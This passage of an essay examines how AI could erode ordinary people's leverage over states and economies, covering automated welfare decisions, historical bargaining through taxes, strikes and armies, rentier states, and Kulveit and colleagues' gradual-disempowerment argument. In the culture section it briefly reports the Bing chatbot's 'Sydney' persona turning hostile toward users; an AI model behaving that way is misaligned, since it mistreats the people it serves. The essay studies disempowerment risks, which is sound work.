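People inside the organisations helped too. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to say that the scheme was unfair. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC in 2015 that staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. An agency that replaces most of its staff with software has fewer people who might warn the public or refuse an order, as some officials and soldiers have done.

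### Government use of AI and the right to a human decision

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi see AI, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way for large societies to simplify information. Public agencies already use it this way, usually to sort cases for officials. In January 2026 the American government began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. A clinician has to approve every refusal, but the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse more. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for benefit advances. Officials make the final decision, but the department found in its own analysis that the program disproportionately selected people from some groups.

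Other governments have limited what the software can do. Since 2018 Canada's immigration department has used a program that can find routine visitor-visa applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone. Amsterdam spent years trying to design a fair program to select welfare applications for investigation. Because the city had decided in advance to check for bias, it discovered in a 2023 test that the program was still biased and dropped it before general use.

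In most of these cases an official still reviews the decision on a screen, at least when it goes against the applicant. How much discretion she has in practice depends on her workload and on what happens to her if she disagrees with the program. An official who has to review 400 cases in an eight-hour day has little more than a minute for each.

European law gives people the most protection. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has normally barred organisations from leaving decisions with legal or similarly serious effects entirely to a computer. National laws can make exceptions if they include safeguards, so automatic speeding fines are still possible. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a benefits office could not avoid the rule by having an official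 approve whatever the program recommends. The AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, but the EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027.

Other countries offer less:

- **Britain** relaxed its version of the European rule in a 2025 law. Organisations may now automate many more decisions, as long as they inform people and let them ask for a human to reconsider.
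- **The United States** has no general right to human review. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the state stops their payments. A White House memorandum gave federal agencies until April 2026 to provide human review and appeals, where appropriate, for AI that seriously affects people's rights or safety, but agencies can waive the requirement and a later president can withdraw it.
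- **Australia** will require many organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. This duty starts on 10 December 2026, but it does not entitle anyone to a human decision.

A right to human review also does little good if the reviewer knows no more than the person who complains. Dutch officials checked the childcare benefit applications that the program marked as high-risk, but the program did not show them the reason for the score.

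## Why states and economies have needed ordinary people

Robodebt ran on software, but the Australian government still needed staff to handle the cases, so somebody inside the department could object. Governments and companies depend on people in many other ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions roughly in line with what people want.

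A café tries to sell coffee that people like because it needs their money, and people have money mainly because other businesses pay them to work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so people supply most of the work and most of the demand. States depend on people too, since even a dictator needs police officers and guards.

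Kulveit and colleagues note that this kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. That also makes it hard to test. The evidence comes from times and places where rulers needed people somewhat more or less than usual. Rulers who needed people have sometimes given them rights and sometimes enslaved them.

### Taxes

The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), traced much of European citizenship to the cost of war. Kings needed money and men, and many bargained with their subjects because resistance could make both slow and expensive to collect. Charles I of England dismissed Parliament in 1629 and raised money without it for eleven years, but he could not pay for a war against the Scots and had to call Parliament again in 1640. Within a year, Parliament had abolished ship money, a tax he had collected without its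 consent, and made him accept a law that it must meet at least every three years.

Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why a ruler might prefer consent to force. Forcing every unwilling taxpayer to pay takes many inspectors and courts. People pay more readily if they expect the government to keep its promises and other people to pay too. She called this quasi-voluntary compliance because the government still punishes cheats. English kings conceded more to Parliament than French kings did to their assemblies, yet by the eighteenth century the British state was collecting a larger share of national income than the French state.

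Kings made these bargains mostly with the rich. The Parliament of 1640 represented landowners and merchants, and a farm labourer had little worth taxing. In 1985 Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that rulers concede most to people whose wealth is easy to move or hide. Lindblom had already described governments courting investors in much the same way.

Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much today. He mentions Mitt Romney, who told donors during the 2012 presidential campaign that 47 per cent of Americans paid no income tax and would never vote for him. Those Americans could still vote, and many paid other taxes. Residents of Washington, DC, by contrast, pay federal income tax but have no voting member of Congress. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence depends more on the need for their work, though that explanation has its own difficulties.

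### Work and strikes

A group can be indispensable and still powerless, as Weber remarked of slaves. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that to have power, a group needs both leverage, from either violence or work, and the ability to coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, illiterate and scattered. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every means of communication. The same reasoning applies to slaves. Several southern American states made it a crime to teach them to read, partly because owners feared that they would organise.

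Borretti adjusted the formula to fit the cases, so its fit with them is not strong evidence. But it also fits a Belgian example well. In April 1893 Belgium's parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the workers' party called a general strike. Within about a week parliament gave all men over 25 the vote, although wealthier and better-educated men got up to three votes each. The electorate grew roughly tenfold. In 1902 an even larger strike demanded equal votes, but parliament refused, and Belgian men got them only in 1919, after the First World War.

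Workers' power also depends on the kind of work they do. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal gave European workers unusual power, because a fairly small number of miners, railway workers and dockers could cut off a country's energy. Oil needs fewer workers, and companies can send a tanker to another port if dockers strike. Borretti makes a related point about France, where services are about four-fifths of the economy but strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country. On this view, office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers. Borretti admits that the view is hard to falsify, since it predicts no loss of freedom until machines replace almost everybody in essential work.

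Needing workers can also give rulers a reason to coerce them. After the plague of 1348–49 killed at least a third of the English population, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but landlords competed for the surviving workers, wages rose and serfdom slowly died out. In Russia, where land was plentiful and peasants were scarce, a law of 1649 finally bound peasants to their lords' estates. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of workers makes serfdom attractive to landowners, because scarce free workers can demand most of what they produce. He added that serfdom also requires a government willing to enforce it.

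### Mass armies and the vote

States needed ordinary men most urgently as soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways made mass armies practical in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Between these two changes, a government that expected a major war might need millions of men willing to fight.

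Campaigners for the vote understood that states needed ordinary men as soldiers. Swedish reformers demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". In Britain, about two-fifths of men could not vote before the First World War. A 1918 law gave the vote to almost all men over 21, men aged 19 or over who had served in the war, and many women over 30.

Mass war also raised taxes on the rich. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage found that countries which raised mass armies for the world wars increased top rates far more than countries which did not. They think the main reason was the argument that if poor men had to risk their lives, it was only fair that the rich should at least pay. In an earlier study of inheritance taxes in nineteen countries, they found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised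 these taxes and little evidence that wider voting rights did.

But the need for soldiers explains the vote less well than it explains these taxes. Prussia had conscription from 1814, yet until 1918 it kept a voting system that gave far more weight to rich men's votes. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. Women in New Zealand got the vote in 1893 without having served as soldiers.

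The need for soldiers helped ordinary people get the vote, and they kept it when that need declined. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and France suspended it around the turn of the century, and neither country took the vote away from the young men it no longer called up. But both governments still needed these men as workers and taxpayers, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the vote would survive if every kind of need disappeared. Taxes on the rich did not last as well. The top American income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, though economic arguments and party politics had a lot to do with that.

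### When soldiers and officials refuse

In October 2000, crowds gathered in Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević give up power, and police ignored an order to fire on them. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports some of the reasons the officers later gave. One thought he had seen a friend in the crowd, and another a cousin.

The political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), studied major campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth think peaceful campaigns attract more participants and make it easier for soldiers and civil servants to change sides. An official who defects to an armed group risks being killed by either side, while a peaceful crowd does not threaten him.

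These successes have become rarer. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s and had been below 34 per cent since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. Campaigns also came to rely on demonstrations and neglected strikes. This would matter a great deal if power comes from being needed, because a weekend march, unlike a strike, doesn't stop work at ports and power stations.

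In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed these changes in the movements themselves. By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth put more weight on a decline in defections, especially by security forces. Governments have learned to purge officers whose loyalty they doubt and to train the rest to resist appeals from protesters. Some bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did with Saudi soldiers in 2011, because they are less likely to have relatives among the protesters. Rulers can therefore reduce their dependence on their own people without any new technology.

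Researchers disagree about how much these statistics prove. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the original results but warned that the data may leave out campaigns that few people noticed. Small peaceful movements that failed early are especially easy to miss. Suppose the data contain 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which 53 succeeded. Their success rate would fall to 26 per cent, the rate for violent campaigns, if researchers had missed about 100 failed nonviolent campaigns and no failed violent ones.

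Crabtree and Holbein (2026) criticise the research more broadly in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They report that some published results contained errors that favoured peaceful resistance, and that its advantage does not hold under reasonable changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan defended their conclusion in an August 2026 working paper. Its title, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, includes the words "surprisingly strong" to describe the evidence.

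This dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns work better than violent ones. The new-risk view depends only on the weaker claim that rulers sometimes fall when enough people stop cooperating, which the critics do not deny. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, lists Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar as countries where youth-led protests recently toppled governments, but also describes how Iran's rulers survived a wave of protests through mass repression. Even a successful protest may change less than its supporters hoped. Bangladesh's next elected prime minister, for example, came from the political establishment.

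### Why elites gave away the vote

People can rarely keep up a strike or an uprising for long, yet the gains can outlast it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered an explanation in "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000). Elites who face a revolt can promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the elites will have no reason to keep the promise once the threat has passed. Extending the vote solves this problem by giving the poor a say in later years too.

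Suppose a revolution would be worth 10 a year to the poor, after costs, but they can threaten one only one year in five. The elites could afford to pay them 20 in that year and would pay nothing in the other four. The poor would then receive an average of 4 a year, so they would do better to revolt. With the vote, they might tax the elites by 12 every year, which is more than they would gain from a revolution, and the elites would prefer this to losing everything.

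The theory fits some of what British politicians said. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the rural riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. But the act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men, who were not the people rioting. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead that many members of the elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to spend less on favours for their friends and more on public goods such as clean water, which growing cities badly needed.

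If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the vote is valuable because it protects people when they cannot revolt. That might give some comfort to those who see disempowerment as existing politics, since a right designed to outlast a temporary threat of revolt might also outlast a permanent loss of leverage. But Acemoglu and Robinson also think elites will sometimes overthrow democracy in a coup if it costs them too much, so the threat of revolt might have to return now and then for the vote to last.

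### A simple model of the bargain

The reasoning so far fits into one inequality. Suppose that a ruler receives an income Y and that citizens supply a fraction d of it. If they all withdraw their cooperation, the ruler loses dY, so that is the most the ruler would concede to avoid it. Withdrawing costs the citizens c, in lost wages for instance, so they will do it only for a concession worth at least c. A bargain is possible only if

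c ≤ dY.

The table gives four cases, with an income of 100 in each.

| Share citizens supply (d) | Cost of withdrawing (c) | Most the ruler would concede (dY) | Possible concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 60 | 5 to 60 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 60 | None |
| 0.04 | 5 | 4 | None |
| 0.04 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 |

In the top row, there is wide room for concessions, but if nothing else changes, it disappears once d drops below 0.05. The second row resembles the Soviet Union, where the state needed its workers but made it extremely dangerous for them to organise. In the bottom row, citizens who lose little by withdrawing still get a little.

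Accounting for slavery and serfdom requires one more quantity, the ruler's cost of forcing people to work. If that cost is 3, the ruler will never concede more than 3, however much people produce. With c at 5, no bargain is possible even when d is 0.6. This answers Weber's objection, but it also weakens the claim that being needed protects people. It protects them only if they can bear the consequences of withdrawing and the ruler has no easy way to force or replace them.

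The model treats citizens as a single person, which overstates their ability to act together. In a real strike, each worker benefits from a concession whether or not she takes part, so many may keep working and hope that others strike. The model also leaves out votes, courts and conscience, so it predicts that people who supply nothing will get nothing. Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a test of that prediction.

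### Oil states

A rentier state lives largely on income such as oil revenue, so it needs little tax from its citizens. If a state's dependence on its people protects them, rentier states should be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money mostly goes to private sellers.

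The evidence that taxes are the reason is weaker. Countries that relied more on ordinary taxes were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced oil's estimated effect by 17 per cent. But the effect of taxes disappeared within two or three years. Ross also cites the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy. Oil exporters also spent more on their armies, so oil may keep rulers in power partly by paying for repression. These findings give Mowshowitz's argument some support.

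Oil-rich countries might also have been undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. The effect of oil also disappears from Ross's 2001 data when each country is compared only with itself, though few oil states changed enough in the 27 years they cover to make this a good test.

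Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used Haber and Menaldo's data to argue that both sides were right about different periods. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. The timing is good evidence for the rentier theory, because oil should free a government from relying on its citizens only when the government gets the money.

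*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites an exception, Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. Dunning thinks that in very unequal societies, oil can make the rich less afraid of democracy, because the poor can spend oil money instead of taxing the rich. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still judged that there was robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. That evidence doesn't show that oil destroys established democracies, which would be closer to what the new-risk view predicts.

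Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived oil. It had given women the vote in 1913, more than half a century before it found oil. By 1995 its fuel exports were about 13 per cent of GDP, not far below Venezuela's 19 per cent, and Ross saw no harm to its democracy. His model suggests that oil harms democracy less in richer countries. An oil discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

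But the Norwegian state has continued to depend on its people. The government puts its oil income in a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, so ordinary taxes still pay for most public services. Most Norwegians also work outside the oil industry. Norway's example therefore shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not how they would fare if the state needed hardly anyone.

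The Gulf states are a harder case for the dependence theory. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, yet they cannot vote or easily become citizens. Qatari citizens pay no income tax and get free health care and well-paid government jobs. The people whom the economy needs most have the least power. The theory can explain the foreign workers' weak position, since employers can cheaply replace them from abroad, but it cannot explain why the rulers are so generous to citizens. The rulers may want to prevent revolt, or they may feel that they owe more to their own people. Either way, a state can treat its citizens well, at least while it is rich, even if it hardly needs their work and gives them little say in how it is run.

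### Schools and pensions

Kulveit and colleagues give public education as an example of what people gain by being needed, since modern economies and armies require educated people. They cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, but her research supports a darker version of this argument. Using data on 109 countries over 200 years, Paglayan found that states began running primary schools, on average, almost a century before they became democratic. In three-quarters of countries, most children had access to primary school before democratization.

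She also found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded schooling after civil wars, when they were afraid of their populations. In *Raised to Obey* (2024), she argues that rulers wanted schools to teach children obedience more than skills. Prussia made school compulsory in 1763, long before it had much industry. These rulers did depend on ordinary people not to rebel. But they met this need by changing what people believed, which is close to the kind of power Lukes described. The children still learned to read, and many later used that skill to organise against their rulers.

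Pensioners seem to contradict the dependence theory, because they no longer work but receive a large part of public spending in rich countries. Borretti notes they may be the most powerful group in Western politics, and suggests people with jobs and guns support the arrangement because they do not want chaos. Pensioners also vote at high rates, but votes cannot be the whole explanation, because Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in 2004 that democracies spent about as much on pensions as autocracies with similar incomes and populations.

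Another explanation is that workers expect to grow old. A government that cut off pensioners would alarm the workers it needs, who have paid contributions for years and often have parents to support. If this is right, pensioners benefit from workers' leverage, as Borretti thinks office workers benefit from lorry drivers' leverage. We can then learn little from pensions about how a state would treat its people if none of them worked.

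### What need explains and what it leaves out

The need of states and economies for ordinary people explains when many concessions were made. Charles I recalled Parliament when he ran out of money, and Belgian men got the vote during a general strike. This need is a weaker explanation of who gets rights, because slaves, serfs and migrant workers in the Gulf have all been badly needed but have had few or no rights.

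The Brazilian voting machines are the best evidence that votes matter apart from voters' economic importance. Health spending rose after the machines let more poor Brazilians cast valid ballots, even though the economy needed them no more than before. Courts can also protect people who have little leverage, as the Australian Federal Court did when it ended Robodebt.

Moral belief has sometimes led states to act against their own interests. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. The Africans it protected could not vote in Britain or withhold anything Britain needed. Slaves in the colonies did have some leverage, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery there. But the naval campaign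 is hard to explain without the many British people who thought the trade was evil.

Votes, laws and moral beliefs take effect through people doing their jobs. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's top election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find 11,780 votes", one more than he had lost the state by. Raffensperger, a Republican who had voted for Trump, refused. Georgians' votes counted partly because the state had to employ someone to certify them, and he thought changing the result would be wrong.

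## How AI could remove that need

Georgia needed a person to certify its votes, so Raffensperger could refuse to change them. If software did his job, and the jobs of police officers, tax inspectors and factory workers, rulers would have fewer people to win over. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually take over most of this work. They think people would then lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system disobeyed its owners or seized power.

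Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the systems' dependence on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
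4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of alignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If alignment declines far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The word "fairly" in the first claim matters to the dispute with the existing-politics view. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not think today's institutions satisfy people completely or in every case, and that they take no position on whether these institutions are just. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, goes further in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calling human control over states "already very weak in a lot of ways". Gilens and Page could therefore be right about American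 policy without refuting the argument, which requires only that people have some influence to lose and that much of it comes from being needed.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions that relied on people have committed genocide and other atrocities. They think this reliance still limited the harm, because a regime that could not keep its workers and soldiers alive would eventually collapse, but AI could remove that limit.

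### The economy

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does an accountant's arithmetic, but the accountant still has to decide which sums to do and what the results mean. If AI can make those judgments too, she can't move up to harder work as earlier workers did.

Competition could force employers to replace workers with AI even if they do not want to. Suppose two insurers each charge £100 for a policy that costs them £95 to provide. One replaces most of its claims staff with AI, which lowers its cost to £80, and cuts its price to £90. If the other keeps its staff because its managers like them and distrust the software, it must either match the new price and lose £5 on every policy, or charge more and lose customers.

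Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures to replace workers with AI. An accountant takes years to train, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people, but face few similar costs for AI. Expectations could also reduce the number of skilled accountants, even if AI improves more slowly than expected. A student who thinks AI will do most accounting by the time she graduates may study something else, and a firm that expects the same may stop training juniors.

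A law could remove some of this pressure by requiring every insurer to have a person check each refused claim, much as the factory laws applied to all potteries at once. But Duvenaud expects public opinion to add to the pressure. He thinks a hospital that lets a human operate will look irresponsible once machines are better surgeons than people.

Relative disempowerment in the economy could look like prosperity. Wages might shrink towards zero as a share of income, while people lived comfortably on shareholdings or government payments. But they would make fewer of the decisions about what the economy produces, and most activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as building more computing infrastructure. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people could no longer afford necessities such as food, even if entertainment were almost free, because AI businesses outbid them for land,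 energy and raw materials.

The second outcome depends on who owns those businesses and what the owners want. If people own them, somebody still benefits from the spending, and critics such as the researcher Tom Davidson doubt that the owners would also lose control.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. People have always had to make culture and pass it on. A recipe spreads because people like the food. Harmful beliefs spread too, but a belief that destroys the communities holding it usually disappears with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand American members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

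If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any human community. Kulveit and colleagues think an early example may be Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in some conversations in early 2023. Users posted these conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in later models' training data. A few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models imitate Sydney. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread mainly because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can develop without people.

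People have clear reasons to use AI for cultural purposes. A chatbot costs little and can offer more patience and attention than most friends can. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it will miss more. The public may also need years to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as it did with spam.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people would become a resource in struggles between ideologies that they barely understood and that AI systems spread. This part of the argument is hard to test because culture has no equivalent of the labour share. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely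 read or watched material people still create.

### The state

A government that taxes AI profits needs less money from workers, and one with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers and police officers. Civil servants and judges could lose work to systems that draft and interpret laws. These systems would be cheaper than officials and, if the government could control them, would follow orders more reliably. Family ties would not restrain a drone as they did the Belgrade police officer, who held his fire partly because he thought a cousin was in the crowd.

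Countries also compete, and their competition may be harder to restrain than competition between insurers, because one law can bind every insurer in a country but there is no world government to stop all countries from automating their armies.

An invented example shows how automation could change a government's income. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital, such as profits, at 20 per cent. Automation triples output but cuts the share paid as wages from 60 to 10 per cent.

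| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on capital | 8 | 54 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 63 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

After automation, the government could lose all its revenue from wages and still have 54, more than twice its original income. Workers have lost more leverage than the table shows. Before automation, a general strike would have stopped most factories and offices, so the government would have lost much of its tax on capital as well. After automation, most production would continue without the strikers.

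The government could afford to compensate workers. Their pay after tax has fallen from 42 to 21, while its revenue has risen by 37, so it could replace everything they lost and still have 16 more than before. Kulveit and colleagues worry that it would have less reason to do so. The example leaves out that many workers own shares through their pensions, so they would pay some of the tax on capital too.

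*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) names this problem after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to do little for ordinary people. Drago and Laine predict in the introduction that AI will "remove the need for regular people" in the economy. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would then get a better return from a data centre than from a school.

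AI could weaken people's position more than oil does in a rentier state. Qatar's rulers hardly need their citizens' labour, but they do need foreign workers, whom AI and robots might also replace. The comparison is weaker for established democracies, since research has not shown that oil destroys them.

Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because free, educated people made their economies grow. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, concluded that liberal democracy is a modern aberration that spread because it made countries richer and stronger. Duvenaud agreed, and added that once people do little of the work, countries that let them take part in government will probably be at a disadvantage. He imagines unemployed citizens whose only income is a government payment. They would have the time and a strong reason to campaign constantly for a bigger payment,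 and governments that found ways to ignore them would be more stable.

The need for an educated workforce can hardly explain why India held its first general election with universal suffrage in 1951–52, when fewer than one in five Indians could read and most worked on the land. Duvenaud's remark that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" also overlooks slaves, whose owners needed their labour. He is more convincing when he makes the narrower claim that rulers who need educated, willing workers have a reason to give them some freedom.

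In relative disempowerment, elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to choose new laws and interpret existing ones. Voters would find it increasingly hard to judge the results. In absolute disempowerment, the government would treat its citizens mainly as a security risk, and it might run on laws that nobody could understand without AI.

### How one loss leads to another

If people lose their wages, they could vote for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". This policy would solve the economic problem, but people would depend on the government for the money they live on. In the tax example, the government could now withhold 21 from workers, who used to be able to withhold 18 from it.

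Other remedies have the same weakness. A government with the power to restrict harmful AI content also gains power over what people can say. More frequent referendums would give citizens more control of the state, but would also give more power to whoever could manipulate public opinion.

The connections between the economy, culture and the state can help people as well as harm them. Tobacco companies used their money to mislead the public and influence governments for decades, but governments eventually restricted smoking anyway. So these connections alone do not show that a loss of human influence over one system will spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on the claim that similar incentives will weaken human influence over all three at once. They point out that AI companies already lobby against some regulation, countries already race to develop AI, and some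 people with AI partners already try to make these relationships more acceptable.

If the three systems' failures share a single cause, they are much more likely to happen together. Suppose each system has a one in five chance of failing people. All three would fail together in one case in 125 if the failures were independent, but in as many as one in five if a single cause produced them all.

People might also use AI to defend themselves. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, since AI systems loyal to their users could warn them about bad laws and help them organise. But he says it might not be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI systems that would help them organise an effective protest.

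### Whether people would still be useful

Many economists would object much earlier in the argument, because people have feared mass unemployment from machines for two centuries and new kinds of work have kept appearing. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in categories that did not exist in 1940. Economists call the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to share out the "lump of labour fallacy".

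Duvenaud accepts that there will always be more useful work to do. He also accepts the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that people could still find work even if AI did everything better. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or plan 20 events in an hour, while a woman can write one report or plan two events. If she plans two events, she saves the system a tenth of an hour, in which it can write ten more reports. An hour of her work is therefore worth up to ten reports.

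But ten reports may not be worth much. Her hour is worth £20 if a report sells for £2, but only 10p if the price falls to 1p. Comparative advantage gives her some work, but not necessarily a wage she can live on. Her wage depends largely on whether computing power stays scarce, because an employer gains little from her work if it can cheaply run a second AI system to plan the events.

Employing people also has drawbacks besides wages. Duvenaud notes that we would not want to employ 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour, even if it were legal, because they are unreliable. He expects businesses to see adults in much the same way once AI is good enough.

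Partial automation can make workers more valuable. Suppose a surveyor spends an hour inspecting each house and another hour writing about it. If AI does the writing for almost nothing, she can survey twice as many houses and may earn more. Her advantage lasts until a robot can inspect the house as well. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a graph, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. If this is right, rising wages today would be poor evidence that people will stay valuable.

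Some obstacles to automation may last a long time. One is tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have but nobody has written down, which Drago discusses in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025). People may also pay for work because a human does it. Computers have been able to beat the best chess players since the 1990s, yet fans still follow human champions. Jobs like these could support many people only if their customers still had an income.

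Official forecasters do not claim to know which of these effects will be strongest. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, set out several scenarios in a February speech (Gioino, 2026, *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*). In one, AI makes a large part of the population "unemployable", but he also suggested that AI could help jobseekers.

### Work and wages in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts workers' share of income in American businesses outside farming at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the year to that quarter, workers produced 2.2 per cent more per hour, but their hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation. The 52.8 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. International Business Times'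 *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports another measure, in which employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter.

Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income, the labour share, happened before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026) describes a sharp fall from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, a stable decade after the financial crisis, and another fall since the pandemic. It finds that technology had some role in the latest fall, and less evidence that companies gained market power. But technology includes much more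 than AI. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment explain most of the recent productivity gains. He also sees no reason why the labour share should stop falling at 50 per cent.

Part of the long-term decline in the labour share may only reflect changes in how businesses record income. If a business owner starts taking her income as profit instead of salary, for example, the measured labour share can fall even though she does the same work for the same money. Economists disagree about how much of the decline reflects such changes, automation or weaker bargaining power, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

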